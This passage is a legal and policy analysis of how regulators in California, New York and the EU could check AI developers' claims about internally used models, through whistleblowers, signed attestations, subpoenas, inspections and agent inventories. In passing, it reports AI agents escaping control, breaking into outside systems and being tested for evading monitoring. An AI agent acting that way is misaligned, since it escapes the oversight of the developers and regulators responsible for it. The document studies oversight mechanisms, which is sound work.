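Financial rewards appear to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and his co-authors attribute much of the gap to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Healthcare companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees can claim these rewards more often. Healthcare differs from other industries in other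 ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the rewards caused the gap.

A reward could also attract weak or invented claims. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested this by studying how employees' lawsuits under the False Claims Act changed when court rulings altered the financial incentive to sue. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government investigated for longer and joined or settled a larger share of the cases, which suggests that the additional lawsuits were not mostly worthless.

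Offering rewards can burden an agency with tips. The SEC's reward programme received about 25,000 in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An office that handles reports about AI developers would have far fewer potential informants, but it might also have only a handful of people able to assess the reports.

SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and neither would the federal bill. Copying the SEC's formula would not help much. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, but only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and a single violation of SB 53 would not qualify because the fine cannot exceed that amount. Even if California dropped that condition, the largest award for one violation would be $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. A meaningful reward would require higher fines or a separate source of money. Some employees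 may already be able to seek a reward under other laws, for example if the developer misled its investors or defrauded the federal government, but an ordinary skipped review involves neither.

### When only a few people know

Employee reports work best when many people know about a breach. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then over 99 per cent if 100 people know, 64 per cent if 20 know and 23 per cent if five know. If a reward doubled each person's chance of reporting, the figure for five people would rise to 41 per cent. In practice, colleagues influence one another. They may share the same loyalty to the team, or each may wait for somebody else to speak.

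Few employees may be in a position to notice a breach, even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything. The developer may limit access to an unreleased model to protect it from theft, and the few people with access may be those most eager to use it. AI agents could reduce the number further. If an agent sets up the training run, changes the permissions and writes the summary, no engineer may notice that a required review is missing. The Labor Code doesn't protect the agent or give it a right to report, because it isn't an employee. The agent's actions may leave detailed logs, but someone who knows what the developer promised in its framework still has to read them.

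This is a serious weakness, and it will probably grow as companies automate more of their research. But the legal duty still helps, because it strengthens the position of employees who know about a breach. Before SB 53, an engineer who objected to a skipped review was only disagreeing with her managers about company policy. California law now treats the same objection as a report of a suspected violation, protects it whether or not she works on safety, and lets the attorney general sue over what she reports. Because her managers know this, they may be less willing to skip the review.

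The protection for employees who report breaches depends on what the company promised in its framework. If the company wrote only that it reviews agents "where appropriate", an engineer may have nothing unlawful to report.

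## Self-certification and officers' signed statements

If no employee comes forward, the state still has the company's own written statements, which commit the company to different degrees. The company can report what it did or certify that it complied with a particular rule. In an officer attestation, a named executive signs a statement of compliance and is answerable if it is false.

In the case of the research group that let a coding agent start training runs without the promised review, the company could truthfully report that it "assessed coding agents this quarter and judged the risk low", because it did assess its other coding agents. But a certificate that it had reviewed every agent before granting permission would be false. If the head of safety had signed that certificate, investigators could also ask her what she checked before signing.

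SB 53 relies on reports and does not require a certificate of compliance or an officer's signature, although a developer that publicly claims to follow its own framework has in effect certified itself. New York's RAISE Act requires similar reports, plus a disclosure statement for its register of developers. It apparently does not require a yearly certificate or attestation.

Executives did sign the White House accord of September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But they signed a voluntary promise about what their companies will do, whereas an attestation would state what the companies had already done and carry a legal penalty if it was untrue.

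### From an assessment to a filing

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model in August to see whether it can evade monitoring, while 300 of its engineers already use the model. The safety team writes an 80-page report on the tests, which someone must condense into an internal-use summary for the state. SB 53 does not specify who writes the summary, so it could be the researcher who ran the tests or a lawyer who has never used the model.

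The Act also specifies very little about what the internal-use summary must contain. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. The text of the Act in AGORA has no such list for internal use. A two-paragraph summary without model names or test scores might therefore be enough. It could omit how many people use the model, what the model may do without approval, which tests the company decided not to run and whether anyone on the safety team disagreed with the conclusion.

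The duty applies to "any assessment", so a document that leaves out a whole assessment probably doesn't comply. A summary that reports a test's reassuring results but omits the alarming ones may be misleading.

The company files the summary through the portal of Cal OES, the Office of Emergency Services. When Mondaq's law firm guide *How GCs Can Get Ahead* appeared, the portal was not ready and the office was offering only contact details for reports.

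Within the office, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the filing, and the Act doesn't require any of them to read it. Michael Chen, who worked on the *Trust but Verify* report with Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined the office, so it has some expertise. It is not publicly known whether he or anyone else with a technical background reads the summaries.

The legislature justified the secrecy by finding that disclosing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The concern is reasonable, since a good summary would describe the weaknesses of a model that thieves may want to steal. But the secrecy also prevents outside researchers from pointing out that a summary lacks detail or contradicts the previous one.

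The two annual reports due in January 2027, on incidents and on employees' disclosures, do not have to cover the summaries, so the public will not learn much more then. The state could publish how many reported incidents were associated with internal use, because the incident form includes a question about that.

No public record appears to show how many summaries the office received in 2026 or whether it questioned any. The nearest evidence concerns published documents. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on *Fortune*, describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would rate every new model from one to three in each of four risk categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the documents for GPT-5.6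 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project replies that the older document has no separate assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have made the missing ratings without publishing them. Still, a small group with no legal powers found the discrepancy because the documents were public.

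### What the state must prove about a false statement

SB 53's ban on false statements is not limited to public ones, so it also covers what a company tells the state in confidence. For example, the ban could apply if a large developer wrote in its summary that every agent with permission to start training runs had first passed a safety review, when one had not.

The attorney general would have to prove that the company made the statement, that it concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and that it was false or misleading. Proving that last point requires the agent's permission record and the review file. The falsehood must also be material, a term the Act does not define. In other areas of law, a false statement is generally material if it could matter to a reasonable person who relied on it. A false statement about a missing review of an agent that can train other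 models would probably be material, but one about a single late review of a harmless tool probably would not.

The state does not have to show that the developer meant to deceive anyone. But the developer may be exempt if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The Act does not specify who must prove this, but California's Evidence Code generally puts the burden of proving a fact on the party whose defence depends on it, so the burden would probably fall on the developer.

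Whether the exception protects the company depends largely on what the statement's author knew and checked. If she relied on an internal database that had always been accurate and that listed every review as complete, the exception probably applies. It does not apply if an engineer had emailed her about the missing review. If she checked nothing, she may have acted in good faith, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable. The reasonableness condition therefore gives companies a reason to check what they file. It does not address vague claims such as "we apply robust safeguards to internal use", because no record could contradict them.

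California is already testing a developer's safety claims in court, mainly under older law. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

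California's attorney general bases his allegation of deception on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it later disclosed. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, but if the state succeeds, it will be partly because OpenAI itself supplied the facts.

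### Signatures in finance

The best-known officer attestations come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company sign a statement with every quarterly and annual report saying that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses.

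Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, and the SEC enforces it through civil cases. Section 906 requires a second, shorter statement and makes it a crime to sign a false one. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet the legal requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer acts wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

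Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 because they must prove what an officer knew, as well as that the officer signed. In an early case, the hospital company HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and one of them, Weston Smith, admitted to false certification. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also signed the reports, but he said the finance chiefs had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

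In 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts, but it is unclear how much investors valued the signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no meaningful market reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006), which covered only bank holding companies, found that share prices rose when the chief executives certified. Neither result shows whether companies reported more honestly.

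The signature may matter more inside the company. An executive who has to sign will often ask the managers below to sign for their own parts first. At an AI developer, the request could reach the engineer who granted the agent its permission, and she would learn that the framework had required a review. More people would then know about the breach, and one of them would have been asked to sign a false statement. But senior executives can also use these lower-level signatures to shift blame onto their subordinates.

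New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, requires a yearly filing on cybersecurity. Since 2023, a company has had to either certify that it materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not, naming the requirements it missed and giving a timetable for fixing them. The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years. An executive whose company fell short therefore has a lawful alternative to signing a false certificate.

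In April 2021, National Securities Corporation, a licensed insurance business, agreed to pay the department $3 million. It had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The department had been investigating four intrusions into the company's systems, two of which the company had failed to report. The certificate allowed the department to add a charge, but the intrusions had exposed the poor security.

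### When companies police themselves

US environmental regulators have long dealt with companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly, corrects it and meets several other conditions. If the company found the violation some other way but meets all the other conditions, the agency reduces that part by 75 per cent.

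Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities use this offer and what happens afterwards. For *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they combined records of disclosures under the policy with facilities' enforcement histories. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

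In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel asked whether facilities that promised to police themselves did so. They followed a sample of industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003, all subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can supplement traditional enforcement but cannot replace it.

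*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), a more favourable study by the same researchers, found that facilities that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these facilities less, and the improvement suggests that this was justified. However, the facilities chose whether to report, so those that did may already have been better managed.

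The comparison with AI is loose, because inspectors can measure what leaves a factory and there are thousands of factories to compare. But SB 53 still has a problem, because California asks developers to police themselves without the routine inspections that made such promises more reliable in the American factories. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement.

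### How outsiders exposed Volkswagen

A false certificate can survive for a long time even when regulators test the product, as happened with Volkswagen. A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate that a model meets emissions limits before selling it in the United States. Volkswagen obtained certificates for its diesel cars by installing software that recognised the official test and turned on the full emissions controls only during it.

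In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson and colleagues, 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat at 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators ran further tests and threatened to withhold certificates for its next models.

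The engineers could test the cars because anyone could buy or hire one. A model in internal use isn't available outside the company, so an official would have to look for substitutes.

The easiest way to check a company's signed statement is to compare it with the company's other documents. When a developer releases a model, it often publishes the results of earlier tests. If those results show that the model could evade monitoring in May, but the company reported no such ability in its summary for that quarter, the office can ask it to explain the contradiction. This works only for models that the company later releases, and by then the internal use may have gone on for months. If an agent has entered someone else's system, the system's owner may also be able to contradict the company.

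Independent testers could examine the model itself. In 2026 California passed two laws that set standards for outside AI audits. One of their sponsors explained that industry should not "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Governor Newsom has since proposed requiring independent verification during training and development as well as after release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Volkswagen case suggests that testers should vary their methods, since a company can prepare for a test it knows in advance.

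Even a perfect test of a model would not show whether a review took place before an agent received its permission, because the model behaves the same either way.

### A draft attestation

An attestation for that duty would need to consist mostly of facts that leave records. The head of safety at a large developer might sign this every three months:

> 1. Between 1 July and 30 September, the company gave 14 AI agents permission to start training runs. The attached list names all of them.
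> 2. The company completed the review that its framework requires for each agent before that agent's permission began. The list gives both dates.
> 3. On 6 October, I compared the list with the company's permission records and found nothing missing.
> 4. The reviews were thorough.
> 5. The company is committed to using its models safely.
> 6. I declare under penalty of perjury under the laws of California that this statement is true.

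| Statement | Could it be proved false? | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The number and names of the agents | Yes | A permission record for a fifteenth agent |
| 2. Review before permission | Yes | A missing review, or one dated after the permission began |
| 3. The officer's own check | Yes | Access records showing that she never opened the files, or a colleague's testimony |
| 4. Thorough reviews | Rarely | A reviewer's admission that he did not read the test results |
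| 5. Commitment to safety | No | Nothing |
| 6. Declaration under penalty of perjury | Only with proof of what she knew | Messages telling her about the missing review |

The fifth statement should be removed. The fourth would be more useful if it gave the hours each reviewer spent and the test results each one read. The third is there because Scrushy successfully argued that his staff had misled him. An officer can plausibly say that about a review, but it is much harder to say it about whether she opened a file herself.

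The form also needs a space for the company to list reviews it missed, like the acknowledgement in New York's cybersecurity rules. An honest entry would admit a breach of SB 53, so California could offer a lower fine for breaches disclosed this way, as the EPA does. The legislature would probably have to act first, because the only rules SB 53 expressly authorizes the Office of Emergency Services to make are about which federal incident-reporting standards can be used in place of California's.

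A dishonest officer could still sign a false statement. The company's permission records would show the fifteenth agent, but the state would need a way to obtain them.

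## Powers to demand information and inspect

The records that would expose a false certificate are on the company's own servers. To get them without the company's agreement, an official needs a law that covers the model and the power to demand or inspect the records. The European Commission has wide powers to demand information, but it is unclear whether they apply to a model that a company never releases. California's SB 53 clearly covers internal use but gives state officials almost no power to check it.

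### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that is never released?

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the research organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides of whether the Act covers it. Much of the argument depends on the difference between an AI model and an AI system. A system, such as a coding agent, combines a model with other components like tools and permissions.

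The argument that the Act covers internal use is simplest for AI systems. Article 2(1) applies the Act to a company that places a system on the EU market or "puts it into service", and Article 3(11) defines that phrase to include supplying a system for its own use in the Union. If engineers in a developer's Dublin office start using an unreleased coding agent, the developer has arguably put it into service.

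The only activity Article 2(1) mentions for models is placing them on the market. This is a serious obstacle to applying the Act to internal use, because the duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks apply to models. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should begin once a model is on the market.

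The first of Pistillo's two replies is that "placing on the market" could include use inside the developer's own business, since Article 3 requires commercial activity but not a sale. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo accepts that it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between the Act's two phrases.

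Pistillo finds the second reply more persuasive. Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Developers usually do this with the models they use internally, because a model without tools or permissions can't do much work.

However, the same recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to what it supplies to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. An agent that writes most of the code for a product on sale is hard to call inessential. An agent that only tidies up old internal scripts probably qualifies for the exemption. A research agent is a less clear case, because no customer uses its work today but next year's product may depend on it.

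Two further exceptions concern research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. On Pistillo's narrow reading, the exception for testing ends when internal use begins, and a model that also fixes bugs in a product fails the "sole purpose" test. A developer could reply that building a better model is scientific research, regardless of who profits from it.

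Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that companies cannot assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act. The question now matters in practice because, according to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's thinking said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemptions.

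No court has ruled on any of this. The text gives fairly good support for covering an agent that does everyday product work in a European office. It gives much weaker support for covering models that a company uses only for research, which may be its most capable ones.

The Commission can avoid part of the dispute by asking about a model that is on sale. Developers that follow the EU Code of Practice must describe how they have used such a model, including to develop other models, and how they plan to use other AI models to improve it. From the answers, the Commission could learn of an unreleased model without first having to show that the Act covers it.

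### The Commission's powers over models

Before August 2026, the Commission could examine an advanced model only if the developer agreed. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that, earlier in the year, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate, through its AI Office.

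The Commission would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. It can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It does not need to suspect a breach. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

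If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. These measures would do little about a model in internal use, because the developer has not released it. An order to reduce the risk could still help, for instance by requiring the developer to remove an agent's permission to start training runs.

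The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details of an evaluation. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that the draft published in March provided for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final text keeps all three and also lets evaluators inspect and change the state of the system while they are using it. Their access may include "all levels of access granted to employees" and can go further.

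The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the developer to learn which tests the evaluators run and to prepare a model to pass them, as Volkswagen prepared its cars for the official emissions test.

The Commission sets a separate deadline for giving access in each decision, and the company must act without undue delay. If the case moves towards a fine, the company has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings. The draft regulation had allowed at least 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

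The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but independent experts may be hard to find because many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

The Commission's own capacity is also limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine models itself.

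Access to the model would do little to prove that a company skipped the coding agent's review. To prove that, the Commission would need the permission record and the review file, which it would have to demand under Article 91.

### Can EU officials arrive unannounced?

In competition cases, Commission officials can arrive at a company's offices without warning, copy its records, seal rooms and question staff. These "dawn raids" are useful when a company might destroy evidence if it knew they were coming.

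Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for general-purpose models, and neither does the implementing regulation. But in July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to give the AI Office powers of entry for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. Under the new Article 75a (in the amending law on EUR-Lex), officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations, and seal premises or records during the inspection.

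These visits can be unannounced because Article 75a refers to the inspection powers in Article 14(4) of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The AI Office must tell the national authority beforehand, but need not tell the company the subject and purpose until it conducts the inspection. It can inspect before it opens a formal investigation. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may ask why the office suspects a breach and whether the planned measures are excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

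An internal coding agent is a system built on the developer's own model, but Article 75a gives limited grounds for inspecting it. The power exists to enforce the Act's rules on systems, and few of those apply to a coding agent. The strict rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The duty to assess large-scale risks applies to the model, and the Commission has no power of entry to enforce rules on models. Inspectors who entered to check a system might find evidence about the model, and Article 75a allows the office to use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. But a company would probably challenge an inspection that used a minor rule on systems as a pretext for investigating a model.

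Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to keep data and documents that the Office may need later. Such an order could preserve evidence without a visit, if it arrives before the company deletes anything.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. According to Mondaq, it asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, independent testing and how they monitor models already on the market, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

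As publicly described, neither set asked for a list of the models that companies use only internally.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions to October, so there may have been an earlier round.

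Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that both companies had told the Commission about their first incidents before publishing them. But in November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission still did not have the full picture. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

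### Demands for documents in the United States

SB 53 requires developers to file internal-use summaries and incident reports with California's Office of Emergency Services, but it does not empower the office to demand the test report behind a summary, question its author, run the model or enter the developer's building.

The attorney general has more options under older law. Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code let the head of a state department investigate possible violations of law and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. The attorney general heads the Department of Justice, so he could demand the coding agent's permission record and question the engineer under oath before filing a lawsuit.

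The attorney general does not need proof of a breach to start an investigation. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court adopted the US Supreme Court's principle from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must be authorised to make the inquiry, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. If the company refuses, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can present its objections there.

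This power makes SB 53 more enforceable than its text suggests. But using it takes time and lawyers, and the attorney general has to choose to use it on AI developers rather than on the many other businesses he oversees. It is also untested as a way to get access to a model. Even if a subpoena produced a copy of the weights, the state would need secure hardware and people able to test the model.

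New York's new office for frontier AI, which will keep the state's register of developers from January 2027, is part of the Department of Financial Services. Its power to make rules might allow it to specify what the regular summaries must contain. It is less clear whether the office can use the department's existing subpoena powers for the RAISE Act, because the legislature wrote those powers for financial regulation.

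New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. The state's courts require some basis for the inquiry, but much less than proof. A series of misleading summaries would probably be enough to justify a subpoena, though one missed review might not be.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents, written answers and testimony. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to answer detailed questions for a general study, even if it suspects none of them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions.

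The FTC could send similar questions about internal use to every large developer. It could not enforce SB 53, so a skipped review would matter to the agency mainly if the company had misled the public about its reviews.

### When inspectors need a warrant

A legislature could add inspections to a law like SB 53, but the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, would limit how they worked. Three Supreme Court decisions set most of those limits.

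In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector who had received no complaint asked to inspect the non-public areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner refused without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one. But it made the warrant fairly easy to get, since an inspector does not need evidence of a violation and can instead show that the business was chosen under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

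In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on dismantling vehicles. The court reasoned that junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect less privacy. Even in such an industry, a warrantless inspection has to meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary for that regulation, and the law must give owners notice of inspections and limit when, where and what officials may search.

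In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a city rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. It held that a hotel must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before it can be punished for refusing. The court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. Hotels did not qualify, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules.

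AI developers would be unlikely to qualify as a closely regulated industry either, because laws like SB 53 are new and mostly require disclosure, and a developer needs no licence to train a model. Catastrophic risk does give the state a stronger argument than it had for hotels, since the court noted that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

If a court did, the state would have to explain why it could not get a warrant first. The state might argue that a company could alter its logs after learning of an inspection. The company could reply that judges can issue warrants without notifying the company. SB 53 would also fail Burger's last condition, because it contains no inspection programme.

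The route in *Barlow's* is more promising. California could authorise one inspection a year of every large frontier developer, in random order, and officials could then get a warrant for each inspection without a tip or an incident. There are so few of these companies that the plan would be easy to defend as neutral. But the legislature would have to pass such a law first, because California's inspection warrants are available only for inspections that another law requires or authorises.

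For most records, a subpoena would do the same job more cheaply, and it satisfies *Patel* because the company can object in court before it has to comply. Its weakness is that the delay leaves time for tampering. The court in *Patel* suggested that police who feared this could guard a hotel's register until the hearing. Officials cannot guard logs stored in a data centre in the same way, so a subpoena for them should come with an order to preserve them.

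### Knowing what to ask for

In practice, an agency can use any of these powers to compel a company to hand over a record only if the agency knows enough to ask for it.

Kwon and Casper described this problem for coverage. A regulator may not be able to establish that a rule applies without facts it cannot yet demand. The problem remains even when the rule clearly applies. Suppose California's attorney general wants to know whether a developer skipped any reviews. If he demands "all records about internal AI use", the company can object that the request would cover most of its engineering work. To demand the review file for a particular agent, he needs to know that the agent exists, and the company has no duty to volunteer the name of an agent he did not ask about.

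In practice, officials usually learn what to ask from outside the formal process. The summer's incidents led to the Commission's November questions, and an employee's report could give the attorney general the name of an agent. Without an incident or a tip, he has to begin with a broad but answerable question, such as:

> List every AI agent that had permission to start a training run at any time between 1 July and 30 September. For each agent, state when the permission began and when the company completed the review its framework requires.

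The company can answer this without searching millions of messages, and the official does not need to name an agent. He can then demand the underlying files for some of the entries. If the company answered falsely, he would have a specific claim to disprove.

This does not solve the problem that Virkkunen's remark points to. A company that doesn't know what its agents did or which permissions they hold can answer honestly and still leave out the case that matters. A regulator would then need to check how the company compiled the list, as well as what is on it.

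### Would registration help?

The law could place a standing duty on developers to answer the question about agents without being asked. New York has taken a first step with its register of developers. A company that files accepts that the law applies to it, or at least makes this harder to dispute later. If a company operates without filing, the office can prove the breach by checking the register. But the register lists only the companies, not the models they use.

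The EU has something closer to a register of models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the criterion for systemic risk or it becomes known that the model will meet it, which may happen before training ends. The Act presumes that a model meets the criterion if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission must also publish a list of such models. But for a model that the developer never plans to release, the duty to notify depends on the same unsettled argument about whether the Act covers it.

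A standing inventory would list the models and agents in internal use, with their permissions and review dates, much like the monthly list proposed earlier to replace the word "extensively". Its main value would be to let an official choose what to inspect. Suppose a developer lists 14 agents each quarter, and each time it skips one agent's review and enters a false date. If the official demands the files for three agents at random each quarter, the chance of picking the unreviewed agent is 3 in 14, or about 21 per cent. The chance of catching the developer at least once in a year is about 62 per cent (1 − (11/14)^4). A developer that expected these checks would have a good reason to complete the reviews.

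A list organised by permission would be shorter and more useful than one with an entry for every variant of a model. The official needs only enough information to identify a file, so the list could use code names and leave out technical details to make it less valuable to thieves.

Random checks of the entries in a company's inventory of AI agents cannot find an agent that the company left out, however many entries officials examine. An omitted agent would still have used the company's hardware and left access records, so officials can rely on the inventory much more if they can compare it with records of hardware use and access.

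California could require an inventory of models more easily than it could introduce inspections, because an inventory would only extend the filings that SB 53 already requires. It would also make the attorney general's subpoenas more useful, because he would know which records to demand. In the EU, the Commission could request a similar list under Article 91 of the AI Act without new legislation, at least from developers that also sell models there. A company could refuse to list models that it considers outside the Act, but the dispute over coverage would then go to court.

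The table shows what each regulator can compel under the laws described here. "Untested" means a general power might apply, but its use for this purpose is unsettled.

| Regulator | Documents | Interviews | Model access | Entry to premises | Usable without prior suspicion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Yes | No express power | Yes, including all the access employees have, and more if needed | No | Yes for documents; an evaluation requires insufficient answers or a systemic risk to investigate |
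| EU AI Office, for systems built on the developer's own model | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | Yes | Yes, in the EU and without notice, with a judge's permission where national law requires it | Yes, though a judge may ask for the grounds |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Only required filings | No | No | No | Yes, for required filings |
| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, under oath | Untested | No power in SB 53 | Yes |
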